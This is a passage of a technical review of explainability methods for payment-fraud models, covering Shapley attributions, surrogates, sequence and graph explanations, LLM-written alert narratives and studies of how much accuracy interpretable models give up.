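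Suppose a model gives a €90 order for printer ink a score of 92 out of 100, although the device is familiar, the amount is ordinary and no fraud heuristic fires. An attribution would still account for the whole score. It might assign most of it to the merchant type and the time since the last payment, which may puzzle an analyst but can be followed up. A surrogate built from the same heuristics would probably give the order a low score, perhaps 15, and the gap between the two scores would show that the surrogate's reasons don't explain the model's score for this payment. The explanation panel would be blank, so the analyst couldn't tell from it whether the model had found a new kind of fraud or made a mistake.

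The panel is more useful when heuristics fire. An unusual amount on a new device is a good reason to phone the cardholder whatever the model's score, and the analyst can truthfully give it as the reason for the call. But it would be wrong to tell a model validator that the device caused the score, because the model may not have used the device data.

### Dividing a score with Shapley values

SHAP, the most widely used attribution method, comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It uses a rule from game theory, the Shapley value, for sharing a team's winnings among its players. The inputs are the players, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for this payment and its average output. The share of input i is

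φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here M is the number of inputs, S is any group of inputs that leaves out i, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the inputs in S are known. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The second is the change in the output from learning i after the inputs in S. The Shapley value is therefore the average change that input i makes over all possible orders.

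This calculation uses the two-flag data from the scorecard example to consider a payment with both a new device and an unusual amount, scored by a model that reproduces the true fraud rates. It uses log-odds because contributions on that scale can be added without producing an impossible probability.

| Known about the payment | Fraud rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10% | −6.9 |
| New device | 0.50% | −5.3 |
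| Unusual amount | 0.99% | −4.6 |
| Both | 0.66% | −5.0 |

Two inputs can be added in two orders, and each order has a weight of one half. The device raises the log-odds by 1.6 if it comes first and lowers them by 0.4, from −4.6 to −5.0, if it comes second, so its average contribution is +0.6. The amount adds 2.3 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, so its average is +1.3. The two averages sum to +1.9, the change from −6.9 to −5.0.

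The device therefore gets +0.6 although adding it to the unusual amount lowers the risk. The arithmetic is right, but it averages a case where the device raises the risk with one where it lowers the risk by a smaller amount. If the customer had used the device before, the fraud rate in this data would triple to 1.96%, but an analyst who sees "new device, +0.6" would expect the payment to look safer.

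*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) partly addresses this by separating out the effect of each pair of inputs. In this example, the device alone gets +1.6, the amount alone gets +2.3, and the combination gets −2.0, so the analyst can see that the combination offsets part of the two separate effects. But a model with 280 inputs has 39,060 pairs, so someone still has to decide which ones to show.

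Researchers prefer Shapley values to simpler ways of dividing up the score partly because Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that give each input one number and add them up, only Shapley values meet three conditions: the shares add up to the score, a missing input gets nothing, and an input's share never falls when the model changes to depend on it more. An older method, which credits each question on the path through a tree, breaks the last condition. In an example from Lundberg and colleagues, increasing the effect of a cough on a disease score reduces the share this method gives the cough.

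For a linear model with independent inputs, the Shapley value of an input is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average. A scorecard's points therefore differ from its Shapley values only in the baseline from which they are measured.

### TreeSHAP and reason codes

The formula requires a value for every possible group of inputs, and the number of groups doubles with each added input. A model with 280 inputs has about 10⁸⁴ groups, too many to calculate the shares directly. TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues developed for boosted trees and similar models, uses the structure of the trees to calculate the shares exactly.

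To find v(S) for one tree, the algorithm starts at the top and, if a question concerns an input in S, follows the branch that matches the answer. If not, it takes both branches and averages the results, weighted by how many training payments went each way. TreeSHAP does this for all groups in a single pass. At each leaf, it records what share of the groups of each size would reach that leaf, because the formula weights groups by size. It then adds up the results for all the trees.

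The time this takes grows with T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the most leaves in any tree and D the greatest depth. Lundberg and colleagues took 0.08 seconds to explain a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10 with 100 inputs. By the same formula, Wu's 500 trees of depth 7 would need two or three milliseconds. That is fast enough for a live payment, but several hundred times as long as computing the score takes.

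TreeSHAP's results depend on how it handles unknown inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical review of these methods, describes two versions that give different answers whenever inputs are correlated. The path-dependent version uses the training counts stored in the tree, as described above. The interventional version fills in unknown inputs with values from a reference set of payments, even if this produces combinations that rarely occur.

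The path-dependent and interventional versions give different attributions here because the two flags are correlated. Both versions average the log-odds of payments instead of their fraud rates, which moves the starting point to −7.7. For a tree that splits on the amount first, the path-dependent version gives the device +1.0 and the amount +1.7, while the interventional version gives them +0.6 and +2.0. Both end at −5.0, but the amount counts for less than twice as much as the device in the path-dependent version and more than three times as much in the interventional one. A firm that stores attributions for auditors should also record which version produced them.

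To produce reason codes, the system ranks the inputs that raised the score and looks up a standard phrase for each of the top few. The example payment would get "amount unusual for this card" and then "device not used before". The ranking depends on whether related inputs are grouped, which the formula doesn't specify. If four versions of one ratio, covering 7, 30, 90 and 180 days, each add 0.2, a single input that adds 0.5 will outrank each of them, although together they add 0.8. A sensible system adds up the contributions of related inputs before ranking them.

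Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, describe the Singapore bank OCBC's system for finding money mules, people whose accounts receive stolen money and pass it on. A LightGBM model scores customers on 280 engineered features. For each customer it explains, the system passes on the ten largest TreeSHAP contributions, chosen by size regardless of direction, so some of the ten may have lowered the score. On test data, the 15 most important features made up only about 46% of the total attribution, so a list of ten can leave out much of it.

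Attributions can also expose a problem in the model. At OCBC, the customer's age had the largest average contribution of any feature, and older customers were more likely to be flagged. Zhang and colleagues treat age as a feature that needs regular review.

### Surrogate models

A surrogate can approximate a model around one payment or across all payments. LIME, the best-known local method, makes altered copies of the payment, scores them with the original model and fits a small regression in which the copies closest to the actual payment count most. The regression's weights serve as the explanation.

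Lundberg and Lee showed that a particular weighting of the copies makes this regression return Shapley values. The resulting method, Kernel SHAP, needs only the model's scores, so it also works on neural networks. It is slower than TreeSHAP, and its results are estimates that vary with the sample of copies.

A global surrogate is usually a decision tree trained to predict the complex model's scores instead of the fraud labels. Its few rules give an auditor a convenient overview, but they are likely to be least accurate for unusual payments, because a small tree must use its few splits on common patterns. This is a serious drawback when 1 payment in 1,000 is fraudulent.

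### Attributing a score to past events

These methods aren't much help when the inputs are learned, because an analyst can't act on knowing that part of the score came from a number with no defined meaning. So researchers have developed methods that trace the score back to something analysts can name, such as an earlier event, a linked account or a concept they use.

*TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) divides a score among the events in a customer's history. It treats each event as a player in the Shapley calculation and removes an event by replacing its values with averages from the training data. It can also calculate shares for features across the whole history, or for one feature of one event.

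A history of 139 events has 2¹³⁹ possible groups of events, so TimeSHAP first prunes the history. It starts from the newest event and works backwards until all the older ones together contribute less than a small threshold, then treats those older events as a single unit. With the chosen threshold, this cut the median history from about 139 events to 14. It also made the results steadier, though the shares still varied between repeated runs by about as much as their average size.

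Researchers at Feedzai tested TimeSHAP on a recurrent network that detects account takeovers, in which a thief gains access to a victim's bank account. In one case the network gave a payment a score of 0.84 after a history of 286 events. The payment itself contributed almost nothing to the score. An event four steps earlier, when someone changed the account's settings from a new location, contributed 0.48, and the payment just before the scored one contributed 0.24. Analysts recognized the sequence of a settings change, a login and a transfer as a typical takeover, which an attribution limited to the current payment would have missed.

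On average, the current event accounted for 41% of the score. TimeSHAP also gave a large share to the customer's age, and a later audit found that the network raised more false alarms for older customers.

### Attributing a score to linked accounts

*GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) looks for a small part of the graph that is enough for a graph network to make nearly the same prediction. It gives each link a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much information passes along it, and gives the accounts' features similar numbers. It adjusts these numbers to keep the prediction as likely as possible while penalizing large explanations, then drops the links with low numbers. On artificial graphs with a planted pattern, it identified the pattern up to 43% more accurately than the alternatives.

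A simpler method is to remove one neighbor at a time and score the account again. In *Explainable AI in Financial Fraud Detection*, Diaconu and Pele (2026) removed links and points from a graph model of the IEEE-CIS card payments and used SHAP to explain boosted trees on the same data. The boosted trees ranked payments better, but the graph model showed connections that the trees couldn't represent.

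Removing neighbors one at a time can understate their combined influence. In the earlier example, card A got a suspicion value of 0.33 because it shared device D with two fraudulent cards, B and C. Without card B, the device's average falls to 0.5 and card A's value to 0.25, a drop of 0.08. Removing only card C has the same effect. The two drops add up to 0.17, but removing both cards takes away the full 0.33, because each card partly compensates when the other is removed. This matters for fraud rings, where many accounts can contribute to the same suspicion value.

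### Explaining a score with named concepts

Concept-based models use the terms analysts think in. *Teaching the Machine to Explain Itself using Domain Knowledge* (Balayan, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) describes a neural network that first predicts concepts such as "suspicious items" and "suspicious payment", then calculates the fraud score only from those predictions. The concepts that explain a score are therefore also the inputs used to calculate it.

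Few payments come with concept labels, so the researchers used the old rule system to create them. Experts made about 300 pairings between rules and concepts. For example, a rule that fires when a customer has tried several cards in a week labels the payment "suspicious customer" and "suspicious payment". The rules labeled 9.3 million payments, and three fraud experts labeled another 1,561 by hand. Training on these hand labels improved the concept predictions by about 14%. The rules provided few labels for innocent patterns, such as a good customer history, because firms mostly write rules to catch suspicious ones.

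A follow-up, *Weakly Supervised Multi-task Learning for Concept-based Explainability* (Belém, Balayan and colleagues, 2021), found that combining rule-based and expert labels beat training on expert labels alone, by 9% for the concepts and 418% for fraud detection. The second gain is so large mostly because a network can learn little about fraud from a few expert labels.

Balayan and colleagues accept that a network may not use a concept the way its name suggests. For example, a prediction of 0.63 for "suspicious items" might also carry information about the time of day if that makes the fraud score more accurate.

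Forcing the score through concepts also reduced accuracy in Feedzai's tests. At a false-positive rate of 5%, a concept network caught 60.6% of fraud, while LightGBM caught 68.3%. Bento, Moreira and colleagues (2022), in *ConceptDistil*, therefore left the scoring to LightGBM and trained a separate network to explain it. One part of this network predicts which of six concepts are present. The other part gives each concept a weight, and the weighted sum is trained to approximate LightGBM's score. An analyst can see, for example, that the device looks suspicious and how much that contributed to the network's estimate of the score.

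The imitation's score differed from LightGBM's by 0.086 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, which gives a fidelity of 91.4% (1 minus the average error). An error of that size is enough to put many payments on the wrong side of a cut-off. An unrestricted network that imitated the score without using concepts reached 93.3% fidelity.

The design has a further weakness on payments like the printer ink order. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so the imitated score is an average of the concept predictions and can't exceed the highest of them. If no concept is present, the surrogate can't reproduce a high score. Because the weights are positive, "good customer history", one of the six concepts, can only add to the imitated fraud score. Allowing negative weights would let it lower the score.

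### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to a payment that would have reversed the decision. To find one, a program alters the inputs, scores each altered payment and keeps the passing version closest to the original.

Suppose a firm reviews every payment with a fraud probability above 0.5%, and the two-flag payment has a probability of 0.66%. With an ordinary amount, the probability would be 0.43% and the payment would pass. With a known device, it would be 1.96% and the payment would still go to review. The counterfactual is therefore "this payment would have passed if the amount had been ordinary". It leaves out the device, which was one of the reasons in the Shapley explanation, and gives a customer something to try.

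Counterfactuals don't show how much each input contributed, and one payment may have several equally small changes that would reverse the decision. Some changes are also impossible, such as having held the account for longer. Precise counterfactuals reveal the cut-off to thieves as well as customers.

### Narratives from language models

A list of ten feature names and numbers is hard for an analyst to interpret, so some firms have a language model rewrite it. OCBC first showed its analysts charts of SHAP values, which they found slow to interpret. The bank now gives a language model the customer's score and the ten feature contributions, and asks it to list warning signs with reasons. It instructs the model to name the features behind each sign and not to speculate.

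Zhang and colleagues compared three models on 20 confirmed mule cases. Independent evaluators rated the texts from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them.

| Model | Factual accuracy | Completeness | Seconds per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.20 | 2.90 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.65 | 3.30 | 20.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 2.55 | 2.80 | 40.4 |

The bank chose GPT-OSS-120B and ruled out Gemma-3-27B because its factual accuracy was low and 40 seconds per alert was uneconomical at the bank's volume. All three models sometimes exaggerated SHAP values, occasionally by a factor of ten, and misread the ratio of incoming to outgoing money. These mistakes are especially a problem for a fraud team because the text reads just as well when a number is wrong.

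In the first month of live use, analysts confirmed 89% of the alerts as mules, compared with 61% under the old rules, and the number of alerts rose from 211 to 302. That implies about 269 confirmed accounts instead of 129. The bank changed the detector and the explanations together, so the result doesn't show what the narratives contributed. In feedback sessions, analysts said the narratives saved them effort, but this wasn't measured in a controlled trial.

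### Checking the text against the evidence

*A Controlled LLM Workflow for Evidence-Grounded Diagnosis of Risk Score Differences* (Dou and Cao, 2026) describes a workflow for explaining why a payment scored differently from similar ones, a question analysts often have. Preparing the evidence in ordinary code and checking the finished text against it is meant to prevent invented reasons.

It first searches past payments that the same model scored. It rescales every input so that none dominates because of its units, then measures the distance between payments. It keeps only payments whose scores differ from the target's by at least 0.2 and selects the nearest ten. Without the minimum gap, the nearest payments would often have nearly the same score as the target, leaving no difference to explain.

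Next it calculates SHAP values and confirms that they add up to the model's output. For each input k, it subtracts the average contribution among the ten comparison payments from the contribution in the target:

Δφₖ = φₖ − (φₖ₁ + φₖ₂ + … + φₖ₁₀)/10

If the amount adds 4.5 to the target's log-odds and an average of 4.4 to the others', the contrast is only 0.1. The amount helps explain why all of them are high risk, but almost none of the gap between the target and the others. An input that raises the target's log-odds by 2.0 and lowers the others' by 0.5 on average has a contrast of 2.5, so it explains much more of the gap.

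The workflow gives each piece of evidence an ID, and the language model must cite these IDs in its diagnosis. A separate program checks the format, the citations and the stated limitations. If the text fails, the model can correct it once.

Dou and Cao tested the workflow on the Fraud Detection Handbook's simulated payments, with an XGBoost model that used 15 inputs. They took 300 payments, 100 from each of three risk bands, and ran each three times with the workflow and three times without it. Both conditions used the same language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with the same files and question.

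| Share of 900 runs | Without workflow | With workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Provided comparison payments | 43.2% | 100% |
| Met the criteria for a score contrast | 1.8% | 100% |
| Used SHAP values | 52.8% | 100% |
| Compared the payment with the model's general behavior | 0.8% | 100% |
| Linked claims to recorded evidence | 0% | 100% |

The choice of comparison payments can change the explanation, as one payment with a score of 0.93 shows. Without the workflow, the language model compared it with payments that also averaged 0.93, and named the amount as the main reason for the high score. With the workflow, the comparison payments averaged 0.38. The amount had raised their scores too, so the difference came mainly from the customer's average spending over the past day and week.

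The evaluation mostly measured whether the language model followed a procedure it had seen in only one of the two conditions. The unguided model had no instructions about the 0.2 gap or the evidence IDs, so its low marks on those rows were almost inevitable. Its irregular use of SHAP is a more informative failure. The checking program confirms that the text matches the recorded evidence, but not that the explanation is good. No fraud analysts took part in the evaluation.

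The selection rule also works less well for some payments. A payment with a score of 0.09 had only 486 eligible comparisons, while payments with higher scores had about 67,000. Its ten nearest comparisons were also roughly twice as far away as theirs. For a payment near 0.5, the rule accepts comparisons with both higher and lower scores, so their contributions can cancel in the average. Searching for higher-scoring and lower-scoring comparisons separately would fix this.

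### What to calculate, and when

A system can return a fraud score first and explain it afterwards. In *ChequeMark* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), staff at the Royal Bank of Canada describe a system for business cheque deposits that returns scores in two or three seconds per batch of clients. A separate program checks the database every ten seconds for scores that need explaining. It calculates SHAP values, measures the influence of linked accounts and has a language model write a few bullet points. If the language model is too slow, the fraud officer gets the structured data without the bullet points. The team ran the service in test environments on synthetic data and reports no results from live use.

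*Explainability Solution Space* (Mestre, Albert and colleagues, 2026) proposes three tiers for card payments, where the system has 200 milliseconds to calculate features, score the payment and produce any immediate explanation.

| When | Method | Estimated time | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every payment | SHAP values | Under 50 ms | Audit records and monitoring |
| Disputes and analyst reviews | Counterfactuals | About 100 ms | Reasons for customers and staff |
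| Every week | Rules from a surrogate tree | Offline | Overview for auditors |

Mestre and colleagues describe the system as one deployed by a European retail bank, but acknowledge in their limitations section that it is a representative profile, not a specific production system. The times they report are typical figures for each method, not measurements. They chose the methods by rating each from 1 to 5 on qualities such as fidelity and ease of understanding. The surrogate rules had a slightly higher total, and SHAP came first only after the researchers multiplied the totals by a speed rating.

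The tiers still make sense, because explanations for customer disputes are rarely needed within 200 milliseconds. Explaining every payment is more debatable. At 4.2 million payments a day and up to 50 milliseconds each, SHAP values could take 58 hours of computing time daily. At the precision and recall in the profile, the system would flag about 3,900 payments a day, and explaining only those would take about three minutes. A firm could explain the flagged payments and a random sample of the rest, which would still let it monitor changes in the model's behavior.

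## How much fraud detection is lost by staying interpretable

A firm that insists on a readable model may have to give up some accuracy, which it could avoid by keeping its most accurate model and explaining the scores afterwards. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) defends Rudin's position that nobody has shown a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability when one counts the whole process of preparing data and correcting mistakes. Very small models are an exception and almost always lose some accuracy.

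Fraud researchers have run enough comparisons to estimate roughly how much fraud detection is lost by staying interpretable. Many of these comparisons used IEEE-CIS, a dataset of 590,540 payments, 3.5% of them fraudulent. The loss varies a great deal depending on whether the firm simplifies the scorer, uses named inputs instead of embeddings, or leaves out raw payment histories.

### A simpler scorer on the same columns

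*Validation-Stage Combinatorial Fusion Analysis for Imbalanced Credit-Card Fraud Detection* tests the scorer directly. The researchers trained several models on 60% of IEEE-CIS, chose each model's cut-off on another 20%, and tested them on the remaining 118,108 payments. The three models below all received the same 218 columns.

| Model | AUC-ROC | AUC-PR | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
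| Logistic regression | 0.833 | 0.347 | 40% | 36% |
| Random forest | 0.905 | 0.598 | 62% | 54% |
| LightGBM | 0.934 | 0.648 | 66% | 56% |

Logistic regression and LightGBM raised nearly the same number of alerts, about 3,700 and 3,500, so their precision and recall are easy to compare. Of the 4,132 frauds in the test data, logistic regression caught about 1,500 and LightGBM about 2,330. Logistic regression therefore missed about 830 more frauds and raised almost twice as many false alarms.

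This test probably overstates what a good scorecard would lose, because its simple model was built carelessly. The researchers replaced each category, such as an email domain, with an arbitrary whole number. Logistic regression multiplies that number by a weight, so a domain with code 40 counts twice as much as one with code 20, even though the codes mean nothing. Boosted trees can split the codes wherever the fraud rate changes. A credit scorer would have grouped the values into bands, given each band its own points and perhaps added a few hand-built interactions.

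Two other comparisons on IEEE-CIS found similar gaps. In *Trusted financial data for agentic commerce* (2026), AUC-PR was 0.414 for logistic regression and 0.696 for XGBoost. *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection* (Uddin and Aziz, 2026) reported 0.168 and 0.469. The scores differ widely between these two papers, but boosted trees led by 0.28 to 0.30 in all three studies.

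*Evaluating Supervised Learning Models for Fraud Detection* (2025) also reports that logistic regression raised few false alarms but missed most of the fraud. This is weaker evidence, because a cut-off set too high lowers recall even when the model ranks transactions well. RIFF's short rule lists caught 38% of fraud, against 53% for LightGBM at the same false-positive rate, a somewhat smaller loss than that of logistic regression on IEEE-CIS.

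### Additive models on European card data

Logistic regression is the least flexible of the readable scorers, so a fairer test would use an additive model. The best-known version is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), developed at Microsoft Research. Its score is

log-odds = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a constant, fⱼ is the curve for feature j, and fᵢⱼ is the joint effect of a pair of features, viewable as a heatmap. The algorithm builds the curves from small trees, cycling through the features and changing each curve only slightly per turn. This keeps the order of the features from deciding which of two related features is credited with an effect.

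Fazel, Bakhtiary and Bigdeli (2026), in *Improving Credit Card Fraud Detection with an Optimized Explainable Boosting Machine*, tested an EBM on the ULB dataset, which contains 284,807 European card payments, 492 of them fraudulent. They compared it with other models on 18 of the 30 features.

| Model | AUC-ROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | 0.983 | 92% | 76% |
| Logistic regression | 0.979 | 77% | 81% |
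| XGBoost | 0.977 | 81% | 82% |
| Random forest | 0.976 | 94% | 76% |

On these figures, an interpretable scorer loses no accuracy, but the result is weaker than it looks, partly because Fazel and colleagues used the EBM to select the 18 features on which they compared the models. A fifth of the dataset also contains only about 98 frauds, so a single fraud changes recall by a percentage point, and differences of a few thousandths in AUC-ROC mean very little. More importantly, logistic regression did about as well as XGBoost, which suggests that ULB contains few interactions for a flexible model to find. Because every reasonable model scores about 0.98 on ULB, it can't show how much flexibility improves fraud detection.

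The inputs aren't readable either, because the data's publishers replaced 28 of the original columns with principal components, weighted mixtures of those columns, to protect customers' privacy. When Fazel and colleagues explain why the EBM flagged one payment, the strongest reason is that component V14 had a value of −3.46. A fraud analyst could follow the calculation but couldn't use it to explain the flag to the cardholder. The ULB results are therefore closer to a simple scorer on learned representations than to a scorecard.

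### Fraud-rate tiers against embeddings

A firm can also keep boosted trees and require only that the inputs be readable. In *Interpretable versus Learned Encoders for High-Cardinality Fraud Detection*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much fraud detection this choice loses on the IEEE-CIS dataset. They varied the encoding of eight categorical columns, including a card identifier with 13,553 values, a device description with 1,786, and billing and email fields, and kept the other 406 columns the same.

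Their readable method, tier grouping, sorts the values of a column into a few risk bands. It first estimates a fraud rate for each value v:

r̂ᵥ = (nᵥ × rᵥ + m × r̄) / (nᵥ + m)

Here nᵥ is the number of training payments with that value, rᵥ is the share of them that were fraudulent, r̄ is the overall fraud rate, and m is 30. The formula in effect adds 30 payments with the average fraud rate to every value, which stops rare values from getting extreme estimates. Suppose an email domain appears on 10 payments, 2 of them fraudulent. Its raw fraud rate is 20%, but with r̄ at 3.5% the estimate is (2 + 1.05)/40, or 7.6%. A domain with 200 frauds in 1,000 payments has the same raw rate, but its estimate is 19.5%.

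The method then sorts the values by estimated fraud rate and divides them into five tiers, and the model receives only the tier number. An auditor can check the tiers directly. For example, outlook.com fell in the top tier with a fraud rate of 16.5%, and comcast in the bottom tier with 1.2%. The number of tiers hardly affected AUC-ROC, which was 0.9537 with three tiers and 0.9556 with seven.

The learned alternative is a small neural network that gives each value of the eight columns an embedding of up to 50 numbers. Han and colleagues trained it to predict fraud, then gave its embeddings to LightGBM. They also tested target encoding, which uses the estimated fraud rate itself; frequency encoding, which uses how common a value is; and one-hot encoding, which gives each common value its own yes-or-no column. All five methods used LightGBM with identical settings. CatBoost, which has its own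 way of handling categories, and TabNet, a neural network for tables, served as outside comparisons.

| Method | AUC-ROC | AUC-PR | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, then LightGBM | 0.9612 | 0.793 | 105 |
| CatBoost | 0.9602 | 0.822 | 565 |
| Target encoding, then LightGBM | 0.9571 | 0.780 | 79 |
| Tier grouping, then LightGBM | 0.9548 | 0.770 | 25 |
| Target encoding, then TabNet | 0.9522 | 0.783 | 1,654 |
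| Frequency encoding, then LightGBM | 0.9518 | 0.763 | 34 |
| One-hot encoding, then LightGBM | 0.9515 | 0.761 | 25 |

The readable tiers score 0.0064 lower than embeddings in AUC-ROC. The difference is statistically significant but small, since the chance that a genuine payment is ranked as more suspicious than a fraudulent one rises only from 3.9% to 4.5%. The readable tiers also score 0.022 lower in AUC-PR. In the fusion study above, averaging the scores of a random forest, XGBoost and LightGBM raised AUC-PR by the same amount without adding any inputs.

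CatBoost had the highest AUC-PR, the measure that matters more for rare fraud, by a clear margin. It doesn't use embeddings. It replaces each category with a fraud rate calculated from the payments that come earlier in a random ordering, a statistic that a person can define in a sentence. Its trees are also different, so the study can't show how much of the lead comes from the encoding.

The training times matter less than they appear to in the table, because all of them are under half an hour and Han and colleagues ran the networks on an Apple computer that is slow for this kind of work.

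Han and colleagues found that embeddings did better than the simpler encodings only when the network learned all eight columns together. When they repeated the test with one column at a time, embeddings did worse on every column, by 0.0009 to 0.0045. Han and colleagues think that the jointly learned embeddings capture which cards, addresses and devices tend to appear together, while a tier describes a single column. An analyst could try to capture some of this by hand, for instance with a fraud rate for each pair of billing address and device, but the study doesn't include such features.

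Learned inputs didn't need more data either. When Han and colleagues cut the dataset from half its size to a tenth, AUC-ROC fell by 0.043 with the tiers and 0.037 with the embeddings. TabNet did much worse, falling to 0.811 with a tenth of the data, though the researchers used its default settings throughout.

The study measures only how much fraud detection is lost by using readable inputs, because all five controlled versions used a boosted-tree model to compute the score. The data's publishers had also anonymised 339 of the other columns, so an auditor could interpret the fraud rates for email domains but not most of the score's inputs.

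Han and colleagues split the payments at random instead of by date, which may overstate the tiers' accuracy. If a criminal used a card in March and again in May, a random split can put the May fraud in the training data and the March one in the test data. The card's fraud rate would then include the May fraud, which a live system wouldn't have had in March. The embeddings also learn from fraud labels and could benefit in the same way, so a split by date might widen or narrow the gap.

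### Trees against neural networks on the same table

Many firms treat boosted trees as the natural choice for tabular data, partly because of two influential 2022 papers, one by Grinsztajn and colleagues and the other by Shwartz-Ziv and Armon. Han and colleagues summarise the papers as finding that boosted trees still matched or beat the neural networks of the time on ordinary tables. Firms that trusted engineered features could take this as evidence that neural networks would not improve their results.

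That conclusion is now out of date for tables in general. A tabular foundation model is a neural network pretrained on many other tables. It takes labelled rows as input and classifies new rows without further training. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), four such models took the top four places at predicting loan defaults. The best, TabPFN-3, had an AUC-ROC of 0.764 without tuning, against 0.750 for a tuned CatBoost. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports an average score of 0.854 for a TabPFN model and 0.828 for XGBoost across 49 classification datasets.

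Tabular foundation models don't always beat boosted trees. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compares TabPFN-3 with boosted trees on eight medical datasets. TabPFN-3 scored higher on diabetes (0.842 against 0.828) and heart disease (0.901 against 0.885), but lower on two sets of intensive-care records (0.792 against 0.819, and 0.759 against 0.792). There seems to be no published test on payment fraud, where a sample of 10,000 labelled rows might contain only ten frauds. These models also take the same engineered columns as boosted trees, so they offer another choice of complex scorer but do little for a firm that wants a readable one.

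Results on IEEE-CIS differ between studies. *SCAFDS* (Uddin, 2026) found that LightGBM far outperformed a recurrent network. *A Regulatory Governance Framework for AI-Driven Financial Fraud Detection in U.S. Banking* (Uddin, 2026) found that a recurrent network outperformed XGBoost when the payments were split at random but did worse when they were split by date. The table lists these results with the others.

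| Test on IEEE-CIS | Boosted trees, AUC-ROC | Neural network, AUC-ROC |
|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | 0.957 (LightGBM) | 0.952 (TabNet) |
| *Validation-Stage Combinatorial Fusion Analysis* | 0.934 (LightGBM) | 0.872 (TabNet) |
| Uddin, *SCAFDS* | 0.962 (LightGBM) | 0.807 (recurrent) |
| Uddin, governance paper, random split | 0.902 (XGBoost) | 0.921 (recurrent) |
| Uddin, governance paper, split by date | 0.900 (XGBoost) | 0.858 (recurrent) |
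| Uddin and Aziz | 0.870 (XGBoost) | 0.925 (graph) |

Boosted trees score between 0.870 and 0.962 on nominally the same task, a spread about fourteen times the gap between tiers and embeddings. Differences in data preparation, tuning and test sets evidently matter more than many of the differences between methods that these papers were meant to measure, and a weak baseline can make almost any method look good.

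The graph network's advantage over XGBoost is an example. Uddin and Aziz linked payments that shared a card identifier, or an address and product type, and their network reached an AUC-PR of 0.633 against 0.469 for XGBoost. But LightGBM reached 0.648 without any links in the fusion study, on a random test set of the same size. Uddin and Aziz also added synthetic frauds to XGBoost's training data, while the graph network learned from the real ones with extra weight. In the fusion study, adding synthetic frauds made by a different method lowered XGBoost's AUC-PR from 0.640 to 0.556. Uddin and Aziz leave open whether the network learned anything from the links or just benefited from averaging similar payments.

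The recurrent network did much worse than LightGBM in *SCAFDS*, but this result is no more conclusive. The network trained on 36,000 sequences of 32 payments each, taken only from card identifiers with at least that many, while LightGBM was tested on the full transaction table. The 13,553 card identifiers average 44 payments each, so one identifier probably covers several customers, and a sequence may not be the history of any single customer. The fusion study describes IEEE-CIS as a flat collection of single transactions, which makes it a poor dataset for measuring how much payment histories help fraud detection.

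The test by date is more informative because it resembles what a firm does. Uddin trained the models on the earliest 75% of the payments and tested them on the latest 25%. XGBoost lost only 0.0017 in AUC-ROC compared with the random split, and the recurrent network lost 0.0626. A blend of the two scored highest on the random split, at 0.929, but fell to 0.890 on the split by date. XGBoost alone did better there, so a firm that chose its model from the random split would have picked a weaker one.

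Hand-built features can drift too. *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (2026) describes a random forest that uses transaction attributes and named measures of each transaction's place in a network. On later data, its AUC-ROC fell from 0.977 to 0.853 and its average precision from 0.925 to 0.537. Illicit transactions became rarer, which explains some of the drop in average precision but not the drop in AUC-ROC. When criminals change their methods, a named feature can lose its predictive value as quickly as an embedding, although an analyst has a better chance of seeing why.

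### Ant International's live trial

The strongest evidence for learned representations comes from a trial on real payments. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* reports that between June 8 and October 14, 2026, Ant International randomly assigned payments to three models: XGBoost, which the company refits periodically; an earlier neural network for tabular data, already in production; and the new foundation model, which combines payment sequences, a graph of connected users and engineered features. The trial covered 30% of the platform's transactions.

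In the first stage, until August 2, all three models scored payments, but the scores were not used to block any. Ant could therefore wait for the chargebacks and count how many frauds each model had ranked in its riskiest 0.5%. In the second stage, each model could intervene on 0.5% of its payments under the same business rules, and Ant compared the money lost.

| Measure | XGBoost | Earlier neural network | Foundation model |
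|---|---|---|---|
| Recall at a 0.5% budget, silent stage | 7.39% | 16.52% | 29.79% |
| Chargeback rate, live stage, adjusted for date | Baseline | −12.5% | −26.1% |
| Loss rate, all the payment businesses tested | Baseline | −18.2% | −37.9% |

The foundation model found four times as much fraud as XGBoost with the same number of alerts. The difference in losses is smaller than the difference in recall, as one would expect, since frauds vary in size and a model that catches 30% of them still leaves 70% of the chargebacks.

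Random assignment makes this much better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, but the live figures need some caution. Ant counted financial records received up to October 25, only eleven days after the last payments in the trial, although cardholders can dispute a fraudulent payment for up to 120 days. The silent stage's figures are more reliable because they had at least 84 days to settle. The trial also assigned payments instead of customers, so a thief stopped by the new model can try again and land in the XGBoost group, raising that group's losses. The live stage may therefore overstate what Ant would save by moving all its traffic to the new model.

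The extra accuracy takes more computing. Fetching a payment's history takes 50 to 60 milliseconds, and the model then takes 47 more on average on a GPU. The limit for the whole decision is 250 milliseconds. XGBoost takes 0.6 milliseconds in Uddin's governance paper, though it too can run only once its features are ready.

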